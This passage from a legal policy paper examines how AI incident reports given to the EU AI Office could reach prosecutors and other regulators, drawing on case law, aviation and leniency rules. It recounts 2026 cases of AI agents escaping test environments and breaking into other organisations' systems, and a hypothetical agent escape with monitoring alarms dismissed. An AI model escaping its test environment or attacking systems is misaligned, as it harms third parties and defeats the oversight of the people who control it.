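A prosecutor may be able to open a case and obtain evidence without the AI Office or any other regulator. Criminal investigations often start with a victim's complaint. If an AI agent has entered a company's server, the company can complain to the police without knowing what the developer told the Commission. The prosecutor can then seek a search of the developer's offices, under conditions set by national law, and seize its copy of the incident report, along with emails and test logs that the AI Office never saw. Prosecutors can also open inquiries into AI products themselves, as in the Paris inquiry into the social network X.

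A firewall at the AI Office does not protect against such a search. The prosecutor's main obstacle is often that the documents are in another country. The European Investigation Order, which lets authorities in one Member State obtain evidence in another, doesn't apply to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. To get documents from there, a prosecutor has to use older treaties on legal assistance. For documents kept only in the United States, the prosecutor normally also needs help from American authorities, which can take months.

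A document that is out of a prosecutor's reach in California may be easier to obtain once a national authority in the EU has a copy. This gives developers a reason to send national authorities only what the law requires, even if they are willing to tell the AI Office more.

### What companies and individuals can refuse to answer

Under EU law, a company under investigation has to hand over existing documents even if they prove it broke the rules. But the Commission may not demand answers that might amount to admitting an infringement that the Commission has to prove. In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, a 1989 case about a suspected cartel, the Commission had asked a chemicals company for details of every step it had taken or considered to support price increases. The Court of Justice regarded this as an attempt to make the company admit to price-fixing.

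A companion judgment, *Court of Justice 18-10-1989 ECLI:EU:C:1989:388* (1989), applied the same rule to the chemicals company Solvay. The Court struck out some of the Commission's questions but upheld the rest of its request. It also held that the Commission can demand facts and documents to define an infringement more precisely, even if it already has proof. In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance confirmed that companies have no absolute right to silence.

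The same limits should apply to a request under Article 91 of the AI Act, because a developer's answers can lead to a large fine. The AI Office could demand an agent's logs, earlier test results and an internal report on the break-in, and could ask when the developer first noticed that the agent had left its test environment. It could not ask why the developer's security measures had been inadequate, because answering would mean admitting a breach of Article 55.

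Orkem gives developers less protection against prosecutors, because the infringement that the AI Office has to prove is a breach of the AI Act, not a crime under national law. A developer could therefore have to answer a factual question even if the facts suggest that someone committed a crime. Whether a criminal court may use the answer is a separate issue.

In the later *Case C-60/92* (1993), the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't let a company refuse to give self-incriminating answers in a purely civil dispute. But the Commission and national authorities may not use such answers to prove a competition infringement or to justify opening an investigation. By analogy, a developer could argue that prosecutors may not use answers that the AI Office compelled, even as a lead. The analogy is imperfect, because the Court was stopping authorities from using civil cases to get round Orkem,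 and Orkem may not entitle the developer to refuse to give the AI Office these answers.

Individuals have stronger protection than companies. Italy's financial regulator, Consob, fined a man known as DB €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after he repeatedly postponed a hearing and then declined to answer questions at it. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), the Court of Justice held that regulators may not punish people for refusing to give answers that might establish their liability for a crime or for an administrative offence with penalties of a criminal nature. It refused to apply the weaker rule for companies to individuals. However, people can't use the right to silence to justify missing a hearing or causing delays.

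An engineer whom AI Office inspectors question about a fatal accident could therefore refuse to give answers that might help convict them. An Article 91 request, however, is addressed to the company, which must reply, and its reply may explain what the engineer did. The engineer's right to silence doesn't prevent the company from handing over the engineer's emails. It is also unclear whether that right prevents the company from pressing the engineer for an explanation under their employment contract.

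The European Court of Human Rights limits how prosecutors can use answers that a person was legally compelled to give. British inspectors had legally required Ernest Saunders, the former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors relied on transcripts of his answers at his criminal trial. The European court held in 1996 that this made the trial unfair. It noted that the protection doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. An engineer could therefore object to prosecutors using their compelled answers, but not to prosecutors using an email written before the investigation.

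These protections depend on compulsion, so they do little for a developer that volunteers information. Replying to a "simple request" about an AI system under Article 75a(3) is also voluntary, although the AI Office can fine a company if its reply is incorrect or misleading. It is less certain whether the protections cover mandatory incident reports. The developer must report, but it largely chooses its own words, so a court may decide that nobody forced it to admit fault. A developer can reduce this risk by reporting what happened and what it has done to prevent a recurrence, without stating whether anyone broke the law.

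## Recent AI cases involving several authorities

Authorities can learn about an AI incident without a report from the developer. For example, an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers can leave traces there, and a chatbot on a social network may produce illegal images publicly. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of where authorities get their facts.

### The agents that left their test environments

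Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave the first public account on 16 July 2026, when it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* notes that the company also told law enforcement. Criminal investigators therefore had a source independent of anything OpenAI later told the Commission.

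OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A day earlier, it had described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

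Hugging Face went on to release a detailed report with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI added seven points to its own announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Thailand's national cybersecurity team could then warn its readers that the OpenAI incident had affected more organisations than first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)). OpenAI later published a technical report of more than 30 pages, which lists key technical events and describes changes to the company's security, monitoring and incident response.

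A serious-incident report to the AI Office would contain much the same information as OpenAI's published report, which any authority can read and cite. A firewall can't protect information that a developer has already published, and the Spanish Banks rule doesn't cover it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient. The table lists the authorities' later steps and the report to law enforcement.

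| Date in 2026 | Authority | Law and power | Documents from another authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Law enforcement | Criminal law; a report from Hugging Face | None known |
| By 26 August | Commission | AI Act; information requests to more than 30 companies | None known |
| 9 October | Commission | AI Act; special meeting of the scientific panel | None known |
| 14 October | US Federal Trade Commission | US law; civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | None known |
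| November | Commission | AI Act; further questions to both companies | None known |
| December, or January 2027 | Commission | AI Act; formal proceedings, which it is reportedly preparing | None known |

The August requests were the Commission's first regulatory step under the AI Act. The Commission asked companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It confirmed the requests on 1 September without naming the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) connects the requests with the summer's incidents.

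News reports differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received the Commission's requests. Stanciuc dates them to October, but Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) suggests that both companies were among the 30 or so the Commission had already contacted, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, first named them in October. The earlier date seems more likely because, according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models.

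The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models can't break out of. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

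These questions suggest that, months after the break-ins, the Commission did not think it had a full count of the incidents from published accounts and papers submitted voluntarily. The developers' own records probably remain the best source for that count. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and Bloomberg's sources thought a decision on formal proceedings could slip to January.

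### The exemption for research and testing

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act therefore doesn't apply to the agents' escapes. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that he thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

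An unnamed Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's argument fits the wording of Article 2(8) better, because the exemption depends on what stage the model had reached, not on where the damage occurred. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent getting out by accident.

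The Commission has two better arguments. First, ThaiCERT reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was no longer testing it before launch. Second, the incidents might show that a developer had assessed its risks badly, which is the theory Bloomberg's sources described. A developer with other models on the market must assess their risks and keep them secure, and a break-out in the laboratory could be evidence of how well it does so.

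Whether the Act applied to the tests affects the legal status of the information as well as any fine. If it didn't apply, OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty under Article 55 to report what happened in the tests. Anything they chose to send would be less well protected against onward use because it was voluntary. The exemption would not help them against other authorities, since neither the GDPR nor the criminal law on computer break-ins has a similar exception for testing AI models.

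### Other authorities and the agent incidents

By early December, no data protection authority or prosecutor in the EU appeared to have announced an investigation into the break-ins, though some may have known about them. In July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. If the intruder had reached personal data, Hugging Face may have had to notify a data protection authority, and such notices are normally confidential.

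The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, may get information separately from one of the companies. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office gained its full powers, and ENISA also supports DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office (Agence Europe). Information from a developer could therefore reach the AI Office through ENISA without any request to the developer. There is no public sign that ENISA passed on anything about the break-ins.

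The scientific panel discussed losses of control at its October meeting. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission, so the public would not normally learn whether they saw company documents. Euronews reported that the members worried about incidents going unreported.

Litigation in the United States could reveal more information. A non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, a suit that OpenAI calls completely without merit. If the case goes ahead, the court may order OpenAI to give the non-profit internal documents. Some of them could become public, and a European authority could then read them without having to request them.

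### Grok and X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted sexualised images of real women and children. Most of this happened in public replies, where journalists, politicians and regulators could see it. Several authorities were already investigating X or Grok for other reasons.

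| Date | Authority | Law and power | Help or material from another authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR; inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok | None known |
| July 2025 | Paris prosecutor | Criminal law; police investigation into X's algorithm | Material from French public institutions |
| November 2025 | Paris prosecutor | Criminal law; extension to posts in which Grok denied the Holocaust | A report from French ministers |
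| Early January 2026 | Paris prosecutor | Criminal law; extension to the sexual images | A report from French ministers |
| 8 January 2026 | Commission | DSA; order to keep documents about Grok until the end of the year | None known |
| 26 January 2026 | Commission | DSA; formal investigation | Cooperation with the Irish media regulator |
| 3 February 2026 | Paris prosecutor | Criminal law; search of X's French offices | Support from Europol, the EU's police agency |
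| 17 February 2026 | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR; inquiry into the sexual images | None known |

The Irish Data Protection Commission was unusually open about what prompted its second inquiry, saying it had been in contact with X since the media first reported on the images some weeks earlier.

The Commission's order of 8 January barred X from deleting documents but did not give the Commission any of them. Such an order can also preserve evidence for other authorities, which can demand or seize it from X without exchanging any files with the Commission. French investigators searched X's Paris offices less than four weeks later, though nothing suggests that the two steps were coordinated.

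The Commission may also have held Model Reports on Grok, because xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice in July 2025 and so promised to send them to the AI Office. It is not publicly known whether the DSA team saw any of these reports, and the consent rule in recital 32 of the Omnibus did not yet exist in January 2026. The team had little need for a Model Report, because the DSA requires a very large platform to assess the risks of a critical new feature before launching it. The Commission was investigating, among other things, whether X had done this for Grok.

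The Paris investigation into X is the clearest example of public bodies supplying material. It began with two complaints in January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official at a French public institution. When the prosecutor brought in the gendarmerie that July, her office said it had relied on its own checks, contributions from researchers and information from several public institutions. It did not name the institutions, which may have sent confidential files on X or only their analysis of public posts.

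French ministers also reported Grok's output to the prosecutor in November 2025 and January 2026. These reports are less informative about transfers because they concerned posts and images that anyone could see on X.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose chatbot app became popular in Europe in January 2025. Its privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China. On 28 January, the Italian data protection authority asked the companies behind the app what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

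DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR and each national authority could act separately. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection authority asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or withdraw the app from German app stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

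It did so under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets any person or organisation notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal. The service must examine the notice and decide what to do, but it doesn't have to agree. The authority could therefore use the DSA without having any enforcement power under it, and probably did so because a GDPR order or fine would have been hard to enforce in China.

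Before sending the notice, the Berlin authority consulted its counterparts in three other German states and informed the national DSA coordinator at the Bundesnetzagentur. This is a documented case of one authority telling another about an AI company, but the information went from a data protection authority to a platform regulator, and the Berlin authority had gathered it itself.

A notice under Article 16 must explain why the content is illegal. An authority that relied on a developer's confidential test results to write one might reveal them to Apple or Google, which develop AI models themselves. The Spanish Banks judgment and the authority's own secrecy rules would both be reasons to leave such results out.

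### How authorities learned of these incidents

The EU authorities named in these cases opened seven investigations or inquiries, if the AI Office's questions count as one. Public facts seem to have prompted six of them, and the seventh, in Paris, began with complaints. The authorities then mostly used their own powers to get what they still needed, through information requests, document orders and a search. There is no public evidence that any of the seven started from a confidential file that a developer had given to another regulator, though the material from French institutions might have included one.

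This suggests that authorities can act without such a file, but it is weaker evidence that they rarely receive one, because an authority that acts on a confidential tip has no reason to announce it and can truthfully say it opened the case on its own initiative. Dow learned what had led to its inspection only because it went to court, and companies that don't go to court may never find out.

The cases are also a poor sample. They became well known because the harm was visible, and visible harm is the easiest kind for an authority to discover alone. Most also predate the powers and gateways that took effect in summer 2026, some of which will matter little before December 2027.

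Authorities might learn of an incident without a victim only from the developer's own account to the AI Office, unless an employee comes forward. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, but it reaches nobody else's computers and the developer shuts it down within minutes. Nobody outside the company would have anything to complain about, and no journalist would see it.

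## One incident report followed through each authority, and rules that could protect it

Suppose in March 2028 an AI agent leaves its test environment, breaks into an online job board's server and copies the CVs of 40,000 EU residents. The developer notices the next morning, shuts the agent down and sends the AI Office a five-page report. The first two pages give the bare facts, including when the break-in happened, which files the agent copied and what the developer has done since.

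The other three pages are a candid analysis of the cause. An engineer had lifted a network restriction so that the test would finish before a launch date. The monitoring tool had flagged two earlier attempts to get out, but a manager dismissed both as false alarms because the team was behind schedule. After the incident, the developer repeated the test 200 times, and the agent got out nine times. The developer also writes that it keeps the monitoring tool for its own products and doesn't offer it to companies that license its models.

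The developer's EU headquarters and the job board are in the same Member State. Like France, that state requires officials to report crimes they learn of at work.

### A voluntary report about a model

In the first version of the example, the agent runs on a model that the developer hasn't released. The developer relies on the AI Act's exemption for testing before launch, so it regards the report as voluntary. The entries in the table apply if the developer is right about this. Those in the "lead" column apply if the authority has also lawfully learned what the report contains.

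| Authority | Gateway | Use as a lead | Use as evidence | Power to get the same material directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | On request, for a case of its own (Articles 75(3) and 88(2)) | Yes | Probably, if it came under Article 75(3) | Disputed, because the Commission alone supervises models |
| Data protection authority | None express | Yes | Unsettled for volunteered papers | Yes, under the GDPR |
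| Competition authority | None for a national authority; DG COMP, inside the Commission, needs none | Yes | Unsettled for volunteered papers | Yes, if it suspects a breach of competition law |
| Prosecutor | A court's request to the Commission (Zwartveld) | Yes | Probably | Yes, by an order or search under national law |

The market surveillance authority would probably receive nothing. It might be investigating another company's recruitment tool, but the AI Office could reasonably decide that tests of an unreleased model are irrelevant to that tool.

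The data protection authority has no gateway, but it may not need one. If the job board finds the intrusion, it will normally have to notify the authority, which can then order the developer to explain what happened. If the job board never notices, the authority may learn of the intrusion only through a remark by an AI Office official.

A competition authority would mainly be interested in the sentence about the monitoring tool. DG COMP could read that sentence without any transfer and then demand the developer's licensing contracts.

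A prosecutor would be more interested in the two dismissed alarms, because they suggest that somebody foresaw a break-in. But no court will ask the Commission for a report that nobody outside the AI Office has heard of. A criminal case is more likely to start with a complaint from the job board, which could lead directly to a search of the developer's offices.

### A compulsory report about a high-risk system

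In the second version, the agent is a recruitment assistant that the developer built on its own model and that employers already use. The developer was testing the released version, so the exemption doesn't apply. Copying the CVs probably infringed data protection law, which would make the event a serious incident that the developer must report to the AI Office under Article 75(1a).

| Authority | Gateway | Use as a lead | Use as evidence | Power to get the same material directly |
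|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Compulsory transfer of relevant information (Article 75(1a)) | Yes | Probably, in its own cases under the AI Act | Only from employers that use the assistant; the AI Office supervises the developer |
| Data protection authority | Compulsory notice (Article 73(7)); documents on request (Article 77) | Yes | Probably, under Article 77 | Yes, under the GDPR |
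| Competition authority | A market surveillance authority's yearly report (Article 74(2)); DG COMP needs none | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if it suspects a breach of competition law |
| Prosecutor | National officials' duty to report crimes; a court's request to the Commission | Yes | Probably, if the Commission produces it; disputed if a national authority does | Yes, by an order or search under national law |

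The report can now reach a prosecutor without anyone asking for it. The AI Office must send the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the developer's home country, and that authority's officials must tell a prosecutor if the information reveals a crime. The developer could object that Spanish Banks requires the authority not to pass on the Commission's papers, but may not learn of the transfer in time to do so.

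The home authority's copy also gives the data protection authority a safer way to get the report, because the home authority, unlike the AI Office, could not dispute that Article 77 applies to it. The AI Office can limit what is exposed this way by sending the home authority only the first two pages, if it considers the analysis irrelevant to that authority's work.

The last column differs between the two tables only for the market surveillance authority. Whether the developer had to report greatly affects what the AI Office passes on, but has very little effect on what the other authorities can demand for themselves.

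### Adding a promise by the AI Office

Suppose the AI Office had promised, before the developer sent its report, not to use incident reports for enforcement. Read literally, the promise would cover only the AI Office's own cases, but every cell in the two tables concerns another authority. A wider promise would also commit the AI Office not to pass a report on unless the law requires it to.

| Cell | Promise not to use the report for enforcement | Promise that also covers passing it on |
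|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report: data protection authority, evidence | **Changes** from unsettled to probably not | **Changes** in the same way |
| Voluntary report: competition authority, evidence | **Changes** from unsettled to probably not | **Changes** in the same way |
| Voluntary report: market surveillance authority, gateway | No change | **Changes in part**: Article 88(2) may close, Article 75(3) stays open |
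| Voluntary report: competition authority, gateway | No change | **Changes**: DG COMP does not see the report |
| Compulsory report: data protection authority, gateway | No change | **Changes in part**: the AI Office could refuse an Article 77 request until a court rules, but must still give notice |
| Compulsory report: competition authority, gateway | No change | **Changes in part**: DG COMP does not see the report, but the yearly report continues |
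| The other 26 cells | No change | No change |

The narrow promise changes two cells because it gives the voluntary report a stated purpose, which it previously lacked. The developer could show that it wrote the report for safety and that the AI Office accepted it on that basis. This would strengthen the developer's argument, based on Spanish Banks, that another authority may not use the report as evidence.

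Neither promise changes the "lead" column or the last column, because those columns describe what other authorities may do under their own laws. But the wider promise makes those authorities less likely to learn of the report.

EU courts can hold the AI Office to a precise and unconditional promise, but only if the promise is lawful. They therefore could not enforce a promise to withhold information that Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to send.

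### The facts and the candid analysis

Most of what the developer told the AI Office also exists somewhere else.

| Item in the report | Where else an authority could find it |
|---|---|
| When the break-in happened and what the agent copied | The job board's logs and its breach notice |
| The lifted network restriction | The developer's record of changes to its settings |
| The two earlier alarms | The monitoring tool's records |
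| Nine escapes in 200 repeat tests | The developer's test logs |
| The decision not to license the monitoring tool | The licensing contracts, or the licensees |
| Why the manager dismissed the alarms | The people involved, and perhaps no other document |

The developer can't keep the basic facts secret for long if someone else has a duty to reveal them. If the developer counts as a controller of the CVs now on its machines, the GDPR also generally requires the developer itself to tell the people concerned within a month that it has their data.

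The manager's reasons are different because, in the voluntary version, the developer could have left them out or never written them down. They are also among the most useful things for the AI Office to know, since other developers may be dismissing alarms for the same reasons.

Competition law already draws a similar line for leniency statements. In its judgment on the Austrian construction cartel, the EU Court of Justice explained that special protection covers a statement a company writes specifically for the authority, but not attached evidence that exists anyway. An authority may never publish verbatim quotations from the statement, but it may publish information from the supporting documents if it respects business secrets.

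The Court reasoned that victims of a cartel have a right to compensation and find it much harder than an authority does to get evidence. The same reasoning would apply to the job applicants. If they sued the developer, they would need the monitoring records and the record of the lifted restriction, but probably not the developer's own explanation of its mistakes.

The 200 repeat tests are a harder case. If the developer ran them to repair the agent, they would exist without any report and so fall outside the protection. If it ran them only because the AI Office had asked why the agent got out, it could argue that the tests belong with the analysis. A rule for AI incidents would need to settle this, because developers often learn the cause of a failure by reproducing it.

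When the report is compulsory, some analysis will exist whether or not the developer is candid with the AI Office, because Article 73(6) requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident and assess its risks. A data protection authority can order the developer to produce that analysis.

Even a rule that protected only the analysis would make it harder for other authorities to investigate. The monitoring records may run to millions of lines, and the analysis would show which two matter. An authority that could demand the records but not read the analysis might never find the alarms.

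### Oral briefings and on-site viewing

The developer could send the two pages of facts and explain the cause in person. The only documents from an oral briefing that another authority could request would be the officials' notes and any slides. An official could still mention the alarms to a colleague elsewhere, and a court could ask the Commission to let the official testify.

A briefing gives more protection against direct demands, because a data protection authority can't order the developer to hand over an analysis that nobody wrote. The authority can still order the developer to answer questions about the incident. The developer would have to give the facts but could probably refuse to admit an infringement.

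Alternatively, AI Office staff could read the analysis at the developer's premises and leave without a copy. The AI Office would then have little to pass on, but the developer would still have the document, which the data protection authority could demand and a prosecutor could seize. On-site viewing is therefore worse than a briefing for a developer worried mainly about these two authorities.

Both arrangements depend on the AI Office's cooperation, because it can demand documents instead. Its officials may also record oral answers when they inspect the provider of an AI system. A private conversation doesn't exempt the developer from filing a compulsory incident report.

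A briefing also has a drawback for safety. Officials can't easily compare a conversation with another developer's account a year later, or have technical experts check it. If developers choose briefings mainly to keep documents away from other authorities, the AI Office will have poorer records of the incidents it most needs to understand.

### Aviation's limits on use and proceedings

EU aviation law restricts both the authority that first receives a safety report and those that receive it later. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report dangerous events within 72 hours of learning of them. They normally report to their employer, which has 72 hours to inform the authority. They can also report hazards that the compulsory scheme doesn't cover. According to Recital 33, the system depends on trust between the people who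 report and those who collect the reports.

Article 15(2) limits the use of this information to the purpose for which it was collected. Member States, the EU's aviation safety agency and companies may not use it, or make it available, to attribute blame or liability, and may not use it for anything other than aviation safety. The rule applies to Member States, not just their aviation authorities, so on its face it also covers a tax office or competition authority that obtains a report.

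Article 16 bars a Member State from bringing a case over an unpremeditated or inadvertent infringement that it knows about only because somebody reported it. If it brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings anyway, it may not use the report against the person who made it or anyone the report mentions. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of the report either.

The protections in Article 16 have two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second resembles gross negligence and covers a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second exception also requires that the conduct caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised safety.

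The scheme leaves criminal law largely to the Member States, which can choose whether to extend the ban on using reports to criminal trials. But Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information. Under Recital 45, these arrangements should cover access to the reports and their use. Victims' right to bring civil claims depends on national law.

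Under similar rules for AI, the engineer who lifted the network restriction might avoid punishment, because they didn't intend a break-in. The manager would be more likely to be punished, because a second alarm makes a risk fairly obvious. The restraint on proceedings would also end once the job board notified the data protection authority, because the authorities would then have a source other than the report. The restraint would therefore matter most for an escape that nobody outside the company had noticed.

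#### What an AI version would need

Aviation law defines a reporter as a natural person, and recital 43 gives individuals' fear of incriminating themselves as the reason for restraining proceedings. AI incident reports come from companies, so an AI version would have to specify whether it protects the developer, its staff or both.

Legislators would need to add an article to the AI Act that covers reports about both models and systems, whether voluntary or compulsory. The article could leave the compulsory gateways in place and restrict how recipients use the reports. It would have to name the authorities it binds, because otherwise they could rely on Article 77 or national law.

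Data protection authorities need separate treatment because, under Article 2(7), the AI Act does not affect the GDPR. This rule has always had two exceptions, which let companies process personal data to correct bias and in regulatory sandboxes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept both. Legislators could add the new article to these exceptions or amend the GDPR itself.

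For prosecutors, the AI version could copy the duty to make advance arrangements. Each Member State would have to make an arrangement for its own authorities, and the Commission would have to make one for the AI Office. An arrangement could provide, for example, that prosecutors ask for the facts first and seek the analysis only if they can show a court why they need it.

Protecting the report would not have to stop the AI Office from making the agent safer. Article 16(5) of the aviation regulation lets authorities take any action necessary for safety. Under an equivalent rule, the AI Office could restrict a model based on information in a report, even if it could not fine the developer.

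#### Whether it would shield wrongdoing

Under such a rule, a developer could neglect security for months and then report an incident first, so that no authority could use its account. Data protection authorities would also object that the rule undermines their independence. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise compliance with data protection rules. In the Schrems case of 2015, the Court of Justice held that a Commission decision can't reduce national authorities' power to examine people's complaints. A rule that stopped these authorities from opening a case because a company had reported itself to the Commission would raise the same concern.

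Supporters could reply that legislators, not the Commission, would set the limit, and that the exceptions would leave the worst conduct punishable. The data protection authority would also still receive breach notices and complaints, and could still demand records. These are good arguments for limiting use of the report, but they do little to justify restraining proceedings, because the job applicants have a right to complain under the GDPR and the authority must deal with their complaints. An AI version would be easier to defend if it copied only the limit on use, at least for data protection authorities.

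### Leniency statements and conditions on transfer

The European Competition Network, which consists of the Commission and the national competition authorities, protects companies' confessions by controlling their transfer. Under Article 31(6) of *Directive (EU) 2019/1 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a national competition authority may send a company's leniency statement to another if the company consents. It may also send the statement if the company has applied to the receiving authority for leniency over the same infringement and can no longer withdraw what it told that authority.

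Under the older rules in the European Commission's *Commission Notice on cooperation within the Network of Competition Authorities* (2004), the receiving authority can instead promise in writing not to use the information, or anything it obtains after the transfer, to punish the applicant or its staff. The 2019 directive doesn't include this option for leniency statements that national authorities send each other.

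The notice also restricts using information as a lead to open an investigation, which few EU rules do. When a leniency application starts a case, the authority handling it alerts the network. The other authorities may not open their own investigations based on that alert, but they may if they learn of the cartel from another source.

Competition law also deals with oral statements better than the AI Act does. National authorities must accept leniency statements orally, or in another form that leaves the applicant without a copy. Under Article 31(7) of the directive, the same conditions on transfer apply whatever form the statement takes. A similar AI rule would give developers one less reason to prefer a briefing to a written analysis, because both would have the same protection from transfer.

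The network's rules bind only competition authorities and, as the Austrian case showed, don't stop transfers to prosecutors. Article 23 of the directive deals with part of the remaining risk. If a company applies for full immunity, Member States must generally protect its staff from individual penalties for the cartel, provided the staff cooperate with the authorities.

#### Adapting the conditions to AI incidents

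An AI version would first define the protected analysis, such as an explanation of an incident's causes that a developer writes for the AI Office. The definition would exclude logs, emails and other evidence that exists anyway, as the leniency rules do. The AI Office could then send the two pages of facts to any authority entitled to them, but it could send the analysis only if the developer consented or the recipient gave a written promise.

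The consent rule for Digital Services Act cases in recital 32 of the Omnibus is already a limited version of this idea. Legislators would have to turn the recital into an article and extend it to the other authorities. They would also have to exempt the analysis from the compulsory transfers in Articles 75(1a) and 73(7), and from national officials' duty to report crimes. The last exemption would be the hardest to get, because it would override national criminal procedure.

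They could not simply copy the wording of the network's written promise. If the data protection authority promised not to use anything it obtained after the transfer, it could hardly fine the developer for the break-in. That can be acceptable in a cartel case, where the confession helps the authorities punish the other members, but in the job board case the developer is the only obvious suspect. A narrower promise would cover the analysis and any evidence the authority would not have found without it.

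Copying the rule about parallel applications would also be a problem. The nearest equivalent to a parallel application is a breach notice that the developer has sent to the data protection authority, and a breach notice brings no immunity. The authority must take the notice into account when it decides on a fine, but that is a much smaller benefit than immunity. Legislators would have to increase that benefit before they could treat a breach notice as a reason to transfer the analysis without consent.

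#### A veto for the developer

Critics would say that a consent rule lets a developer suspected of breaking the law decide who may read its own incident report. The written promise again raises the question of independence, because a data protection authority would have to limit its own case before reading the analysis. The EDPB has asked for wider powers to share confidential information, so it would probably oppose both.

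The authority could refuse to make the promise and investigate with its own powers. For reports about models, it would lose very little by refusing, because it has no express right to the AI Office's files today. This reply is weaker for high-risk systems, because the new rule would take away some of the access that Article 77 gives. That is a reason to protect only analysis that the Act doesn't require, so that the investigation required by Article 73(6) would remain available.

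Limited in this way, the leniency model would probably shield less wrongdoing than the aviation model. It would protect a particular document, whereas the aviation model can restrict proceedings over the conduct itself. Under the leniency model, the data protection authority could still fine the developer if it proved its case from the monitoring records.

#### An agreement without legislation

A quicker option might be a signed statement, which is how national competition authorities agreed to follow the rules in the 2004 notice. The AI Office could propose a similar statement to market surveillance and data protection authorities. These authorities could agree, for instance, to request the facts of an incident first and to ask for a volunteered analysis only if the facts were not enough.

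Such an agreement would bind only the authorities that signed it. It could not change the duties to transfer information under the AI Act or to report crimes under national law. A data protection authority would also have to be free to depart from it when a complaint required it to, so a developer could rely on the agreement only as a description of what the authority would normally do.
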